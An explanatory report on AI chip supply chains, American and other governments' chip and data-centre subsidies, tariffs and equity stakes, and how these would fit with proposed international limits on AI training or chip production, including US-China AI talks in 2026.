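# National AI and chip industrial policy and international limits on AI development: are they compatible?

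## What is chip and AI industrial policy, and what would a limit on AI development restrict?

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what a country produces. The usual tools are subsidies, tax credits, tariffs, government purchases, state ownership and trade rules. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments apply these tools to AI systems and to AI chips, the processors designed for building and running those systems. Chipmakers usually sell these processors with a stack of fast memory beside them, and data centres install them by the thousand. A government practises industrial policy when it pays part of the cost of a chip factory, puts a tariff on foreign chips, or tells its ministries to buy from a domestic AI company.

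Researchers, campaigners and some officials have proposed international agreements that would restrict how far companies and states may develop AI. A development limit is an agreed restriction on making AI more capable. The best-known version is a cap on the computation a developer may use to train a model. As of late November 2026, no binding agreement of this kind appears to be in force, so any assessment of whether one could coexist with chip subsidies has to rely on drafts, proposals and current policy.

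Chip and AI industrial policy and limits on AI development are less opposed than they first appear, although the former increases the supply of AI chips and the latter would restrict what people do with them. Making an AI chip involves half a dozen industries in several countries, and some rules described as limits on AI would not affect factories at all.

### How an AI chip gets made

Chip production starts with design. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, who have drafted a treaty against the development of superintelligent AI. Nvidia's engineers work out where a chip's tens of billions of transistors should go, then send the layout to a manufacturer, because Nvidia has no chip factories of its own. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and Huawei does so in China, so Nvidia's lead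 is smaller if one counts chips that never go on general sale.

The manufacturer is nearly always TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its factories, called fabs, build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines print a pattern on the wafer with light, etch it and add new material. They repeat these steps dozens of times, and a single wafer takes months to finish. The campaigners estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. They also say that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, the five-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants support. "Five-nanometre" is the name of a generation and no longer measures anything on the chip. The campaigners' notes describe the industry in late 2025, and newer chips have been moving to later nodes.

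A fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength, to make the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. A government can therefore pay for an advanced fab's building, power supply and engineers and still depend on ASML for the equipment.

The memory comes from elsewhere. AI chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. HBM consists of ordinary memory chips stacked and joined by thousands of vertical connections. Two or three companies dominate this market. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.

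In packaging, a plant mounts the processor and memory stacks on one base so that data can pass between them quickly. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips too, largely in Taiwan, and a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when there are plenty of wafers. After testing, the chips go to contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build them into servers for data centres. The biggest buyers are American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), and the United States has more AI data centre capacity than any other country.

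A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. EUV machines are the clearest example, followed closely by advanced wafers and HBM. Nobody seriously disputes ASML's monopoly on EUV machines or the small number of HBM makers, though the campaigners have a stake in calling the chain narrow because their treaty depends on inspectors being able to watch it. Relying on so few foreign suppliers also makes governments nervous, which is a large part of why they want plants at home.

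### What the chips are for

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In training, the developer makes a model by running text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number that a developer spends on training a model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is

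training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, an older chip that researchers still use as a unit of account, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. The run would then take nearly 4,800 chip-years, or about 19,000 H100s working for three months. These are round numbers for illustration, but they show why developers buy chips in such quantities.

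Inference takes less compute than training each time it runs, but it runs far more often. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from this model takes around 10^15 FLOP, or a few seconds on one chip. Sixty billion such answers use as much compute as the training run. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that total in two months.

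So a country that had given up large training runs might still want a great many AI chips to run the models it already had. But the same chips can also train new models. If that country had 100,000 H100-equivalents (any mix of chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s) running models, and a fast enough network connected them, it could switch them to training and finish the run above in under three weeks. A state's breakout time is how long it would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to build what the agreement forbids. A large stock of chips shortens breakout time, whatever the owners bought them for.

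Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a training method, the model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever worked. The attempts are inference, and they can account for most of the computation. Anyone drafting a cap on training compute has to decide whether to count them.

### Four kinds of international rule

Suppose a government pays a third of the cost of a new chip factory, and chip designers order AI processors from it. The effect of an international rule on that factory would depend on what the rule restricts.

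A limit on AI development could restrict how AI is used. For example, by the American account, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 on the principle that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Armed forces would have to change how they work to follow such a rule, but chip fabs would not.

A limit on training comes closer. It usually sets a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which the agreement bans a run or requires approval. An agreement could, for instance, ban any run above the 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. AI developers and data centres, including those that rent out chips by the hour, would have to comply. The fab could still make any number of chips, but each one it shipped would add to the stock that inspectors had to track and would shorten somebody's breakout time. A subsidy for the fab would be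 lawful under this kind of agreement but could make the agreement harder to enforce.

A limit on chips or fabs would directly affect chip factories. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It would let member states trade AI chips and chipmaking equipment under monitoring, and would cut off non-members. If monitoring proves infeasible, the campaigners' fallback is to ban the production of new AI chips altogether and check that fabs make only other chips or have shut down. Even then, the public money spent on a fab would not necessarily be wasted, since some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone processors, but the fab would lose what is probably its most lucrative work. The campaigners argue that inspectors could tell the two kinds of chip apart because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.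 That is a fair description of finished chips, but inspectors would have less to go on at the wafer stage, before the memory is attached.

Last, states can accept duties to share information. The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments announced in September 2026, is a modest example that does not involve chip factories. A duty to declare how many advanced wafers or HBM stacks a country makes would also fall in this category, but it would require fabs to disclose their production records.

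Whether a limit applies depends as much on the type of plant as on the type of rule. A fab that makes older chips for cars and washing machines falls outside all four examples, though the same subsidy programme may pay for it.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, have begun to talk about AI, and their agreements so far concern sharing information and how AI is used. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government then published its own list of the visit's results.

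The Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under its seventh item, the two countries will create a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November and add a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, has the same substance but calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House listed the new term among the things both leaders had agreed on. The Chinese list has no such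 item, and according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* the foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording".

The two texts' passages on AI match in substance, but contain little detail. Neither gives a figure for training compute, mentions chips or provides for verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. Even the incident channel lacked a definition of an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which events would trigger it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear.

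US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel before the September summit, has been the most specific about what the dialogue might cover. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he suggested the two sides could work out how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond states. On 10 November, he said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could one day help states check compliance with a limit on AI development, but they would not slow development on their own.

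Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him stating two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second rule would allow machines to run smaller operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody can tell which version the presidents had in mind.

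The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology "under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description, but Xinhua attributes the position to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. For now, the only source for the understanding is one American official's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

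HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, citing Reuters, reports that Trump told the American network NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails on AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what that meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. He was describing a shared opinion, but after Shenzhen, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presented it as an agreement to establish guardrails. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails, and neither do the September passages on AI.

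None of these understandings obliges anyone to limit AI development, whether by training smaller models, buying fewer chips or building fewer fabs, and Trump has said repeatedly that he does not want an agreement that would. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to work together against misuse. After the Washington summit, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China officially favours a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, but that concerns who makes the rules, and the Chinese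 statements on the two summits do not propose a limit on AI capability.

The competition over chips has continued during the talks. Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200s they may buy under licence because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He also insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He seems to be right, since a government can keep a human in the chain of command without limiting its subsidies for chip factories.

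Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf club in Miami. In September both governments said the leaders intended to attend each other's summits.

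## Why do governments want chips and AI made at home?

If Bessent is right, Chinese companies are passing up American chips so that China's chip industry can grow. US administrations have spent about five years trying to move American companies off Taiwanese chips. Both cost more than buying from the cheapest supplier, and governments give several reasons for paying the difference. Most of these reasons would still hold, at least in part, if states agreed to limit AI development, but the wish to reach advanced AI before anyone else would not.

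### Insurance against losing Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. In January 2026 Bessent told the World Economic Forum that losing Taiwan's chip plants to a blockade or an attack would be "an economic apocalypse", and said the island makes 97 percent of high-end chips. In his New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle gives 90 percent and notes that Bessent's figure is slightly above industry estimates. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates 62 percent for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), probably because it counts more kinds of chip as advanced.

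Bloomberg's economists estimated the damage by first working out how many chips each industry would lose. They assumed that output falls in line with chip supply, since a carmaker that lacks one chip cannot finish the car. Then they added the effects of lost trade, blocked shipping and a fall in financial markets. On these assumptions, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of GDP. The American economy would shrink by 6.6 percent, the European Union's by 10.9 percent and South Korea's by 23 percent. A year-long blockade without a war would cut world GDP by 5.3 percent and American GDP by 3.2 percent.

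The blockade is a fairer test of the case for home fabs than a war, because most of the loss would come from missing chips. In a war, part of the loss would come from the end of trade between the two countries, which American fabs could not replace. But Bloomberg Economics considers a full blockade unlikely and expects one would last well under a year.

In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, hired the consultancy McKinsey to estimate the effects of companies getting no chips from Taiwan. According to Mickle, who saw the confidential report, American output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent. That is a bigger American loss than Bloomberg expects from a war. The association stood to benefit from a large subsidy law, and Biden administration officials who wanted that law had encouraged the study, so neither had much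 reason to look for a low number. The estimate isn't absurd, though, because Bloomberg's own figure for a war rises above 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stops altogether. The size of the loss depends largely on how long companies can manage with stockpiles and substitutes, which has never been tested.

### What it costs to build somewhere else

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States range from about 10 percent to several hundred percent, mainly because they measure different things. TSMC says that building a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. But machines make up a large part of a fab's cost, and ASML and the other toolmakers charge the same in both places. The analysis firm TechInsights spread all costs over the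 wafers a plant produces and estimated a gap of only about 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*.

Other estimates fall in between. A Morningstar analyst said in CNBC's *Trump's push for American-made AI chips hits TSMC's margins* that TSMC's American chips cost 20 to 50 percent more, depending on the timing of subsidies and tax credits. Industry executives told Mickle that the gap was more than 25 percent. In 2020 the consultancy BCG estimated that building a new fab and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more in America than in Taiwan and 50 percent more than in China. It attributed 40 to 70 percent of the difference to government incentives. A good part of the gap that American subsidies have to close therefore comes from other governments' subsidies.

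I put most weight on the 10 to 30 percent range for a company's later plants. TechInsights' *TSMC's True Cost* (2025) argues that the higher figures describe the first fab at a new site, with an untrained workforce. Companies negotiating for public money also have an interest in making the cost gap look large.

Europe's position looks similar for older chips. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* compares identical plants making 28-nanometre chips, the kind used in cars and industrial equipment. Building one, excluding the machines, costs at least twice as much in Europe or the United States as in Taiwan. Plants in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with about 24 months in the West. A wafer made in Germany costs about $4,000. A subsidy of roughly half the investment, which Germany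 gave a recent project, lowers that to about $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

McKinsey attributes half of the American cost gap to labour, while TechInsights puts labour at under 2 percent of total cost. Both could be right, since an advanced fab spends far more on machines per worker than a 28-nanometre one.

TSMC can afford its overseas fabs. It expects them to take 2 to 3 percent off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 percent later, and that margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A complete national supply chain would be far more expensive, so governments that want insurance against supply disruptions pay for only part of one. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) estimates that the global division of labour saves $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and that chips would cost far more without it. BCG's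 *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* estimates that full American self-sufficiency would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including more than $400 billion in government incentives.

### Is the insurance worth the premium?

A rough calculation helps here. The yearly value of the cover is

annual chance of disruption × loss × share of the loss that home fabs avoid.

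In Bloomberg's scenario of a year-long blockade, the loss is 3.2 percent of an American economy of about $30 trillion, or $960 billion. If the premium is $50 billion in subsidies, about the size of the programme Congress passed in 2022, spreading it over ten years makes it $5 billion a year.

The share of the loss avoided is harder to estimate. EMSNow's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* reports an industry projection that the American share of world chip capacity will rise from 10 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2032. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of the less advanced ones. The four-point gain would replace between 6 and 13 percent of the lost chips, so a tenth is a reasonable first guess. The United States might avoid more of the loss if it kept the output for itself, and 25 percent can serve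 as an assumed figure for that case.

The annual chance is also a guess, because Bloomberg gives no number. At 1 percent, the cover is worth 0.01 × $960 billion × 0.10, or about $1 billion a year, a fifth of its cost. The table shows the annual chance at which the subsidy would pay for itself.

| Assumed loss to the US economy | Break-even chance if home fabs avoid 10% of it | Break-even chance if they avoid 25% |
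|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade: 3.2%, or $960 billion | 5.2% a year | 2.1% a year |
| US-China war: 6.6%, or $1,980 billion | 2.5% a year | 1.0% a year |
| The chip industry's estimate: 11%, or $3,300 billion | 1.5% a year | 0.6% a year |

The war row probably overstates the subsidy's value, because part of the loss would come from severed trade, so home fabs would avoid a smaller share of it. On the other hand, fabs last longer than ten years, allies would also benefit from the extra supply, and governments may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure a house. Someone who puts the chance of a blockade at 2 or 3 percent a year could defend the programme on these numbers, but at one in 500, stockpiles would be a better option to consider.

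American fabs also provide only partial protection against a blockade of Taiwan. Mickle found that, as of February 2026, Nvidia's first American-made AI chip still had to travel to Taiwan for packaging. During a blockade, an Arizona fab that relied on Taiwanese packaging would produce wafers that nobody could turn into finished AI chips. TSMC's latest American investment includes packaging plants, which may do more to protect the chip supply than another fab would.

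A tariff is a much more expensive way than a subsidy to insure against a blockade. *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, estimates that a blanket 25 percent tariff on chips would cost the United States more than $58 billion in its first year and $1.6 trillion over ten years. If the tariff secured no more capacity than the subsidy, the annual chance of a blockade would have to be about 60 percent for the tariff to be worth its cost.

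### Military supply, know-how and jobs

Armed forces want chips that no adversary can cut off or tamper with, which is a sound argument for a small domestic industry. BCG estimated that a $50 billion incentive programme would lead to 19 advanced fabs in ten years, twice as many as without it, and that these would cover the needs of American defence and aerospace. The fabs would also supply many civilian customers, so military need alone justifies fewer than 19. Armed forces that train and run AI systems also have reason to want data centres at home, where a foreign provider cannot limit access during a crisis.

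The value of knowledge is harder to estimate. Engineers learn by running a fab, and when they change jobs they take that knowledge to other fabs and to suppliers of machines and materials. McKinsey describes this exchange in established chip clusters, and finds workers in Taiwan about 30 percent more productive per hour than those in mainland China. Economists call a benefit that reaches companies that didn't pay for it a spillover. Spillovers can justify a subsidy because no single company would pay for the others' gain. BCG argued in 2020 that as American chip manufacturing shrank, the industry would struggle to stay at the forefront of new processes and chip designs.

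BCG's history of the industry shows that the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, yet American companies kept taking 45 to 50 percent of the industry's revenue throughout. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company without owning a chip factory. The United States did lose know-how in manufacturing, where Intel fell behind TSMC, but a foreign company's branch plant may not be the best way to regain it. Mickle describes an unofficial Taiwanese rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology in Taiwan first, and customers complained that the chips made in Arizona were a generation behind.

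Jobs are the weakest of these arguments for chips, though they appeal to politicians. BCG expected its 19 fabs to create about 70,000 direct jobs for $50 billion of public money, or about $710,000 per job. Suppliers and builders would also hire people, but almost anything else the government could spend $50 billion on would create jobs too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds that official job figures are often inflated and include low-paid temporary work.

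Tax revenue may matter more in future. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of those companies could lose much of its tax base. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives this as one of several arguments for domestic computing power. The argument holds only if the government collects the tax, but India, for example, has offered foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday.

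### Freedom from pressure, and the means to apply it

A country that buys its chips or its AI services abroad may have to do what the seller's government wants. The seller can raise prices, serve its own customers first or stop deliveries under sanctions. Building at home reduces this risk but does not remove it. A new European fab for advanced chips would still need American and Japanese machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a data centre that Microsoft runs in Kenya, which remains largely foreign infrastructure, with foreign chips and models that go out of date unless the provider updates them. The host government still benefits, because it can tax and inspect a building on its own territory, and a company that has invested in it cannot easily leave.

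Governments also like to hold something that other countries need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large share of the world's AI data centres to the oil that gives OPEC members their influence. They think even a single-digit percentage share could cause real harm if its owner could credibly take it offline. In Taiwan, the best-known case, many people speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for the island's chips will deter China from attacking and bring other countries to Taiwan's aid.

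Bloomberg's estimates give this some support, since they show China losing 11 percent of its GDP in a war and 8.9 percent in a blockade. American chip executives used similar reasoning in 2021, when officials warned them about an invasion of Taiwan. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told them that countries would seize territory even when it damaged their own economies. This kind of shield probably deters a government that is still weighing the economic damage, but it is much less effective once the government has decided to accept that damage.

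The American insurance policy is meant to replace the dependence on Taiwan's chips that serves as Taiwan's shield. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chipmaking to move to the United States, and the more that moves, the less the United States has to lose if Taiwan falls. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that joint work on AI chips could instead strengthen the shield by tying the two countries' companies together. Even so, states cannot all gain from holding a chokepoint at once. A chokepoint is valuable because few countries have it, so each country that builds its own version reduces the value of everyone else's.

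### Reaching advanced AI first

Some governments and their advisers want domestic chips and data centres because they expect very capable AI to determine which countries are powerful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should stay ahead of China because authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and would be more likely to hide accidents. They add that a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. They say they want to shift relative progress in democracies' favour without speeding up AI development overall.

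I doubt that a subsidy can do that. It adds chips and data centres to the world's total, and the other side can respond with its own subsidies. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip supply chain since 2014. The same paper estimates that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips in 2025 as were produced for American companies, and that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters against China's 14 percent. If a clear lead allows a country to be cautious, the United States already had one, yet the paper recommends building faster. Rivals may also try to stop the leader, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage a project that comes close to dominance.

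### How far subsidies can move a data centre

Any of these arguments could lead a government to pay for data centres as well as fabs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what would attract data centres. It compares the same data centre in ten countries over twelve years, with 100 megawatts of power and Nvidia's GB200 chips. The owner rents out the chips, initially at about $10 an hour each, and keeps them busy 70 percent of the time. The model subtracts building costs, electricity, staff and taxes, replaces the chips every four years, and discounts future income at about 6 percent a year. On these assumptions, an American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion after costs. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

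| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| The owner can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |

A year's delay matters most because income from the chips arrives later. The paper estimates that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and its ranking of the ten countries largely follows those times. India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster. About 80 percent of the initial investment goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little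 difference. The paper concludes that subsidies "must be very large to move the needle significantly", and that governments should focus on permits and grid connections.

The advice is sensible, though what counts as "very large" depends on how close the competing countries are. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is only about 3.5 percent of the data centre's value, roughly what American state tax incentives are worth. An ordinary tax break could therefore decide between those two, but it would not make up for Germany's delays. The authors call their conclusions tentative. They assume equal revenue in every country, although they found South Korean prices 23 percent higher, and their model discounts by whole years, so a short delay can look better or worse than it is.

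Germany's fab subsidy covered half the investment and brought the cost of a wafer close to Taiwan's, so a government with enough money can buy its way into chipmaking. Government money for data centres, by contrast, mostly goes to companies that would have built them somewhere anyway.

### Which arguments survive a limit?

If the major powers agreed to ban training runs above a threshold, everyone complied, and existing AI models stayed in use, governments would have almost as much reason as before to insure their chip supply. A blockade of Taiwan would still stop car factories and cut off replacements for the chips that run those models. By Bloomberg's count, industries that use chips directly account for almost $6 trillion of the world's output, and most of that does not involve training new AI. Governments would not need to insure as many AI chips, however. If the agreement banned all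 production of AI chips, a government could justify only fabs for other kinds of chips.

The military reason for making chips at home would similarly remain under an international agreement. Armies would still need processors for missiles and radar, and computing power for whatever AI the agreement allowed them. Manufacturing know-how would also keep its commercial value, but it would worry inspectors, because engineers would still know how to run a fab long after their country had shut it down.

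Under a limit on AI development, jobs and tax revenue would depend on how much business data centres kept. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data centre's value. If a fall has a similar effect, a limit that reduced revenue by 5 percent would lower that value more than a year's delay would. Before signing an agreement, a finance ministry would want to know whether developers would rent less computing power because they could no longer train larger models, or use the spare chips to serve more customers with existing models.

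An agreement might make governments want even more to be free of foreign pressure. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It would cut non-members off from AI chips, and a member without its own fabs could fear the same treatment in a dispute over compliance. Other members might prefer it to stay dependent so that they could threaten to cut it off. Members that controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain would keep that control, and could use it both to enforce the agreement and to serve their own interests.

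The goal of reaching advanced AI first is incompatible with an international limit, because a government that had accepted the limit would be asking taxpayers to fund what the agreement forbids. It could still present its chip production as a precaution against countries outside the agreement, or against the agreement's collapse, but it would then be paying to shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to build the forbidden AI after abandoning the limit. The milder goal of staying ahead could be compatible for the leading country, since a limit that stopped every country at its current level would preserve its lead without further subsidy, though the country in second place would also recognize this.

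### One programme, several reasons

Governments give several reasons for the same subsidy, which makes it difficult to sort subsidies by motive and tell negotiators which ones to worry about. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Summary of BCG Report* (2020) recommended one set of incentives for innovation, secure supply chains and military chips. The AI Now Institute found that the Biden administration similarly justified its programmes as a way to compete with China, make supply more resilient and create good jobs. The institute complained that nobody had explained what public good more AI would serve. Combining reasons wins votes, because a senator who cares little about Taiwan may care a great deal about a factory in his state. If an international agreement rules out one reason, the government can also drop it and keep building for the others.

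Spending is a somewhat better guide to a government's motives. A government that mainly wanted insurance would fund packaging plants, stockpiles and older chips for cars. One that mainly wanted to win a race would fund the newest processes and the largest data centres, and would be unlikely to tax its own developers' servers. The United States has subsidised advanced fabs and threatened tariffs on the chips its AI companies import, which fits neither description well. Even a clear pattern of spending would leave room for doubt, because an advanced fab built as insurance could still make chips for a race.

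## How does the United States promote domestic chip and AI production?

Motives are hard to infer from spending, so negotiators would learn more from the terms of each American programme: whether it adds AI computing capacity or only moves it between countries, which government has legal authority over that capacity, and what the recipient promises in return. The answers vary, partly because different branches of government run the programmes. Congress funds plants through grants and tax credits, the Commerce Department takes shares in some of the companies it funds, and the president sets tariffs and makes export deals.

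### Grants, loans and the tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to help build chip plants and about $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department negotiates an award for a particular project, then pays in stages as the company finishes buildings or installs machines. It can also make loans. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three plants in Phoenix, Arizona. Intel, Micron and Samsung each won between $4.7 billion and $7.9 billion in grants.

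In return, recipients promise not to substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, and the department can demand its money back if they do. The largest recipients also agreed to share any profits far above their forecasts. None of these terms restricts what buyers may train on the chips.

The same act created an investment tax credit, which is probably worth more to chipmakers than the grants. The credit originally covered 25 percent of the cost of building a plant for chips or chipmaking machines. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for plants that enter service from 2026. If the credit exceeds the tax a company owes, the Treasury pays it the difference, and the total is uncapped. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona. If only half of that qualified at the 35 percent rate, the credit would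 be about $29 billion, more than four times the company's grants.

The credit has a similar ten-year restriction on expansion in China. To claim it, companies must begin construction by the end of 2026, a deadline that the CHIPS Act set and the 2025 law left in place. The deadline gives companies a reason to break ground this year, even on plants they will not need for some time. Officials can write new conditions into a grant, but Congress would have to change the tax code to add conditions to the credit.

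### Shares in return for subsidies

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reports 10 percent for roughly $11 billion. The higher figure includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The government had also already committed the $8.9 billion, as $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces.

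Intel got no new subsidy, but received much of the money it had already been awarded sooner and on easier terms. The government gave up its right to reclaim the earlier grant or share in Intel's profits, and dropped most of the construction milestones. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of Intel if the company gives up majority ownership of its fabs, which makes selling them less attractive.

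The Commerce Department now routinely asks for shares in the companies it funds. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, covering work that includes advanced packaging and AI memory. In October it promised $389 million to four more (ExecutiveGov, *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*). Two of those four are developing fusion power, and only Vertical Semiconductor is working directly on equipment for AI data centres, in its case chips that deliver electricity to the racks. All eleven companies give the government minority stakes without control. Mediafax reports that the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 federal deals for shares across the whole economy between the start of 2025 and July 2026, worth $29.9 billion.

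Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, objected that the law was never meant to have the government take a large stake in a company. A passive stake gives the Treasury a share of whatever Intel earns from AI chips, but it would not let officials order Intel to stop making them. Officials would need a law or a licence rule to do that.

### Tariffs, and the promises companies make to avoid them

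In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers processors within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, so it applies to AI chips but not laptop processors (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). It has seven exceptions, including one for American data centres, the largest market for these chips, so an American cloud company pays no tariff on Nvidia processors it imports for its own servers. Much of the tariff's effect is on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, including those that Nvidia may sell to China under licence.

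The exception for data centres is provisional. A Commerce Department report that would help decide its future was due on 1 July but had not appeared by 27 August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, estimated that ending the exception would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or build abroad roughly $450 billion worth of planned capacity. The association's members include some of the biggest buyers of AI chips, so its figures are probably on the high side. Still, losses of this kind are plausible, and a tariff meant to bring fabs to the United States could push data centres abroad.

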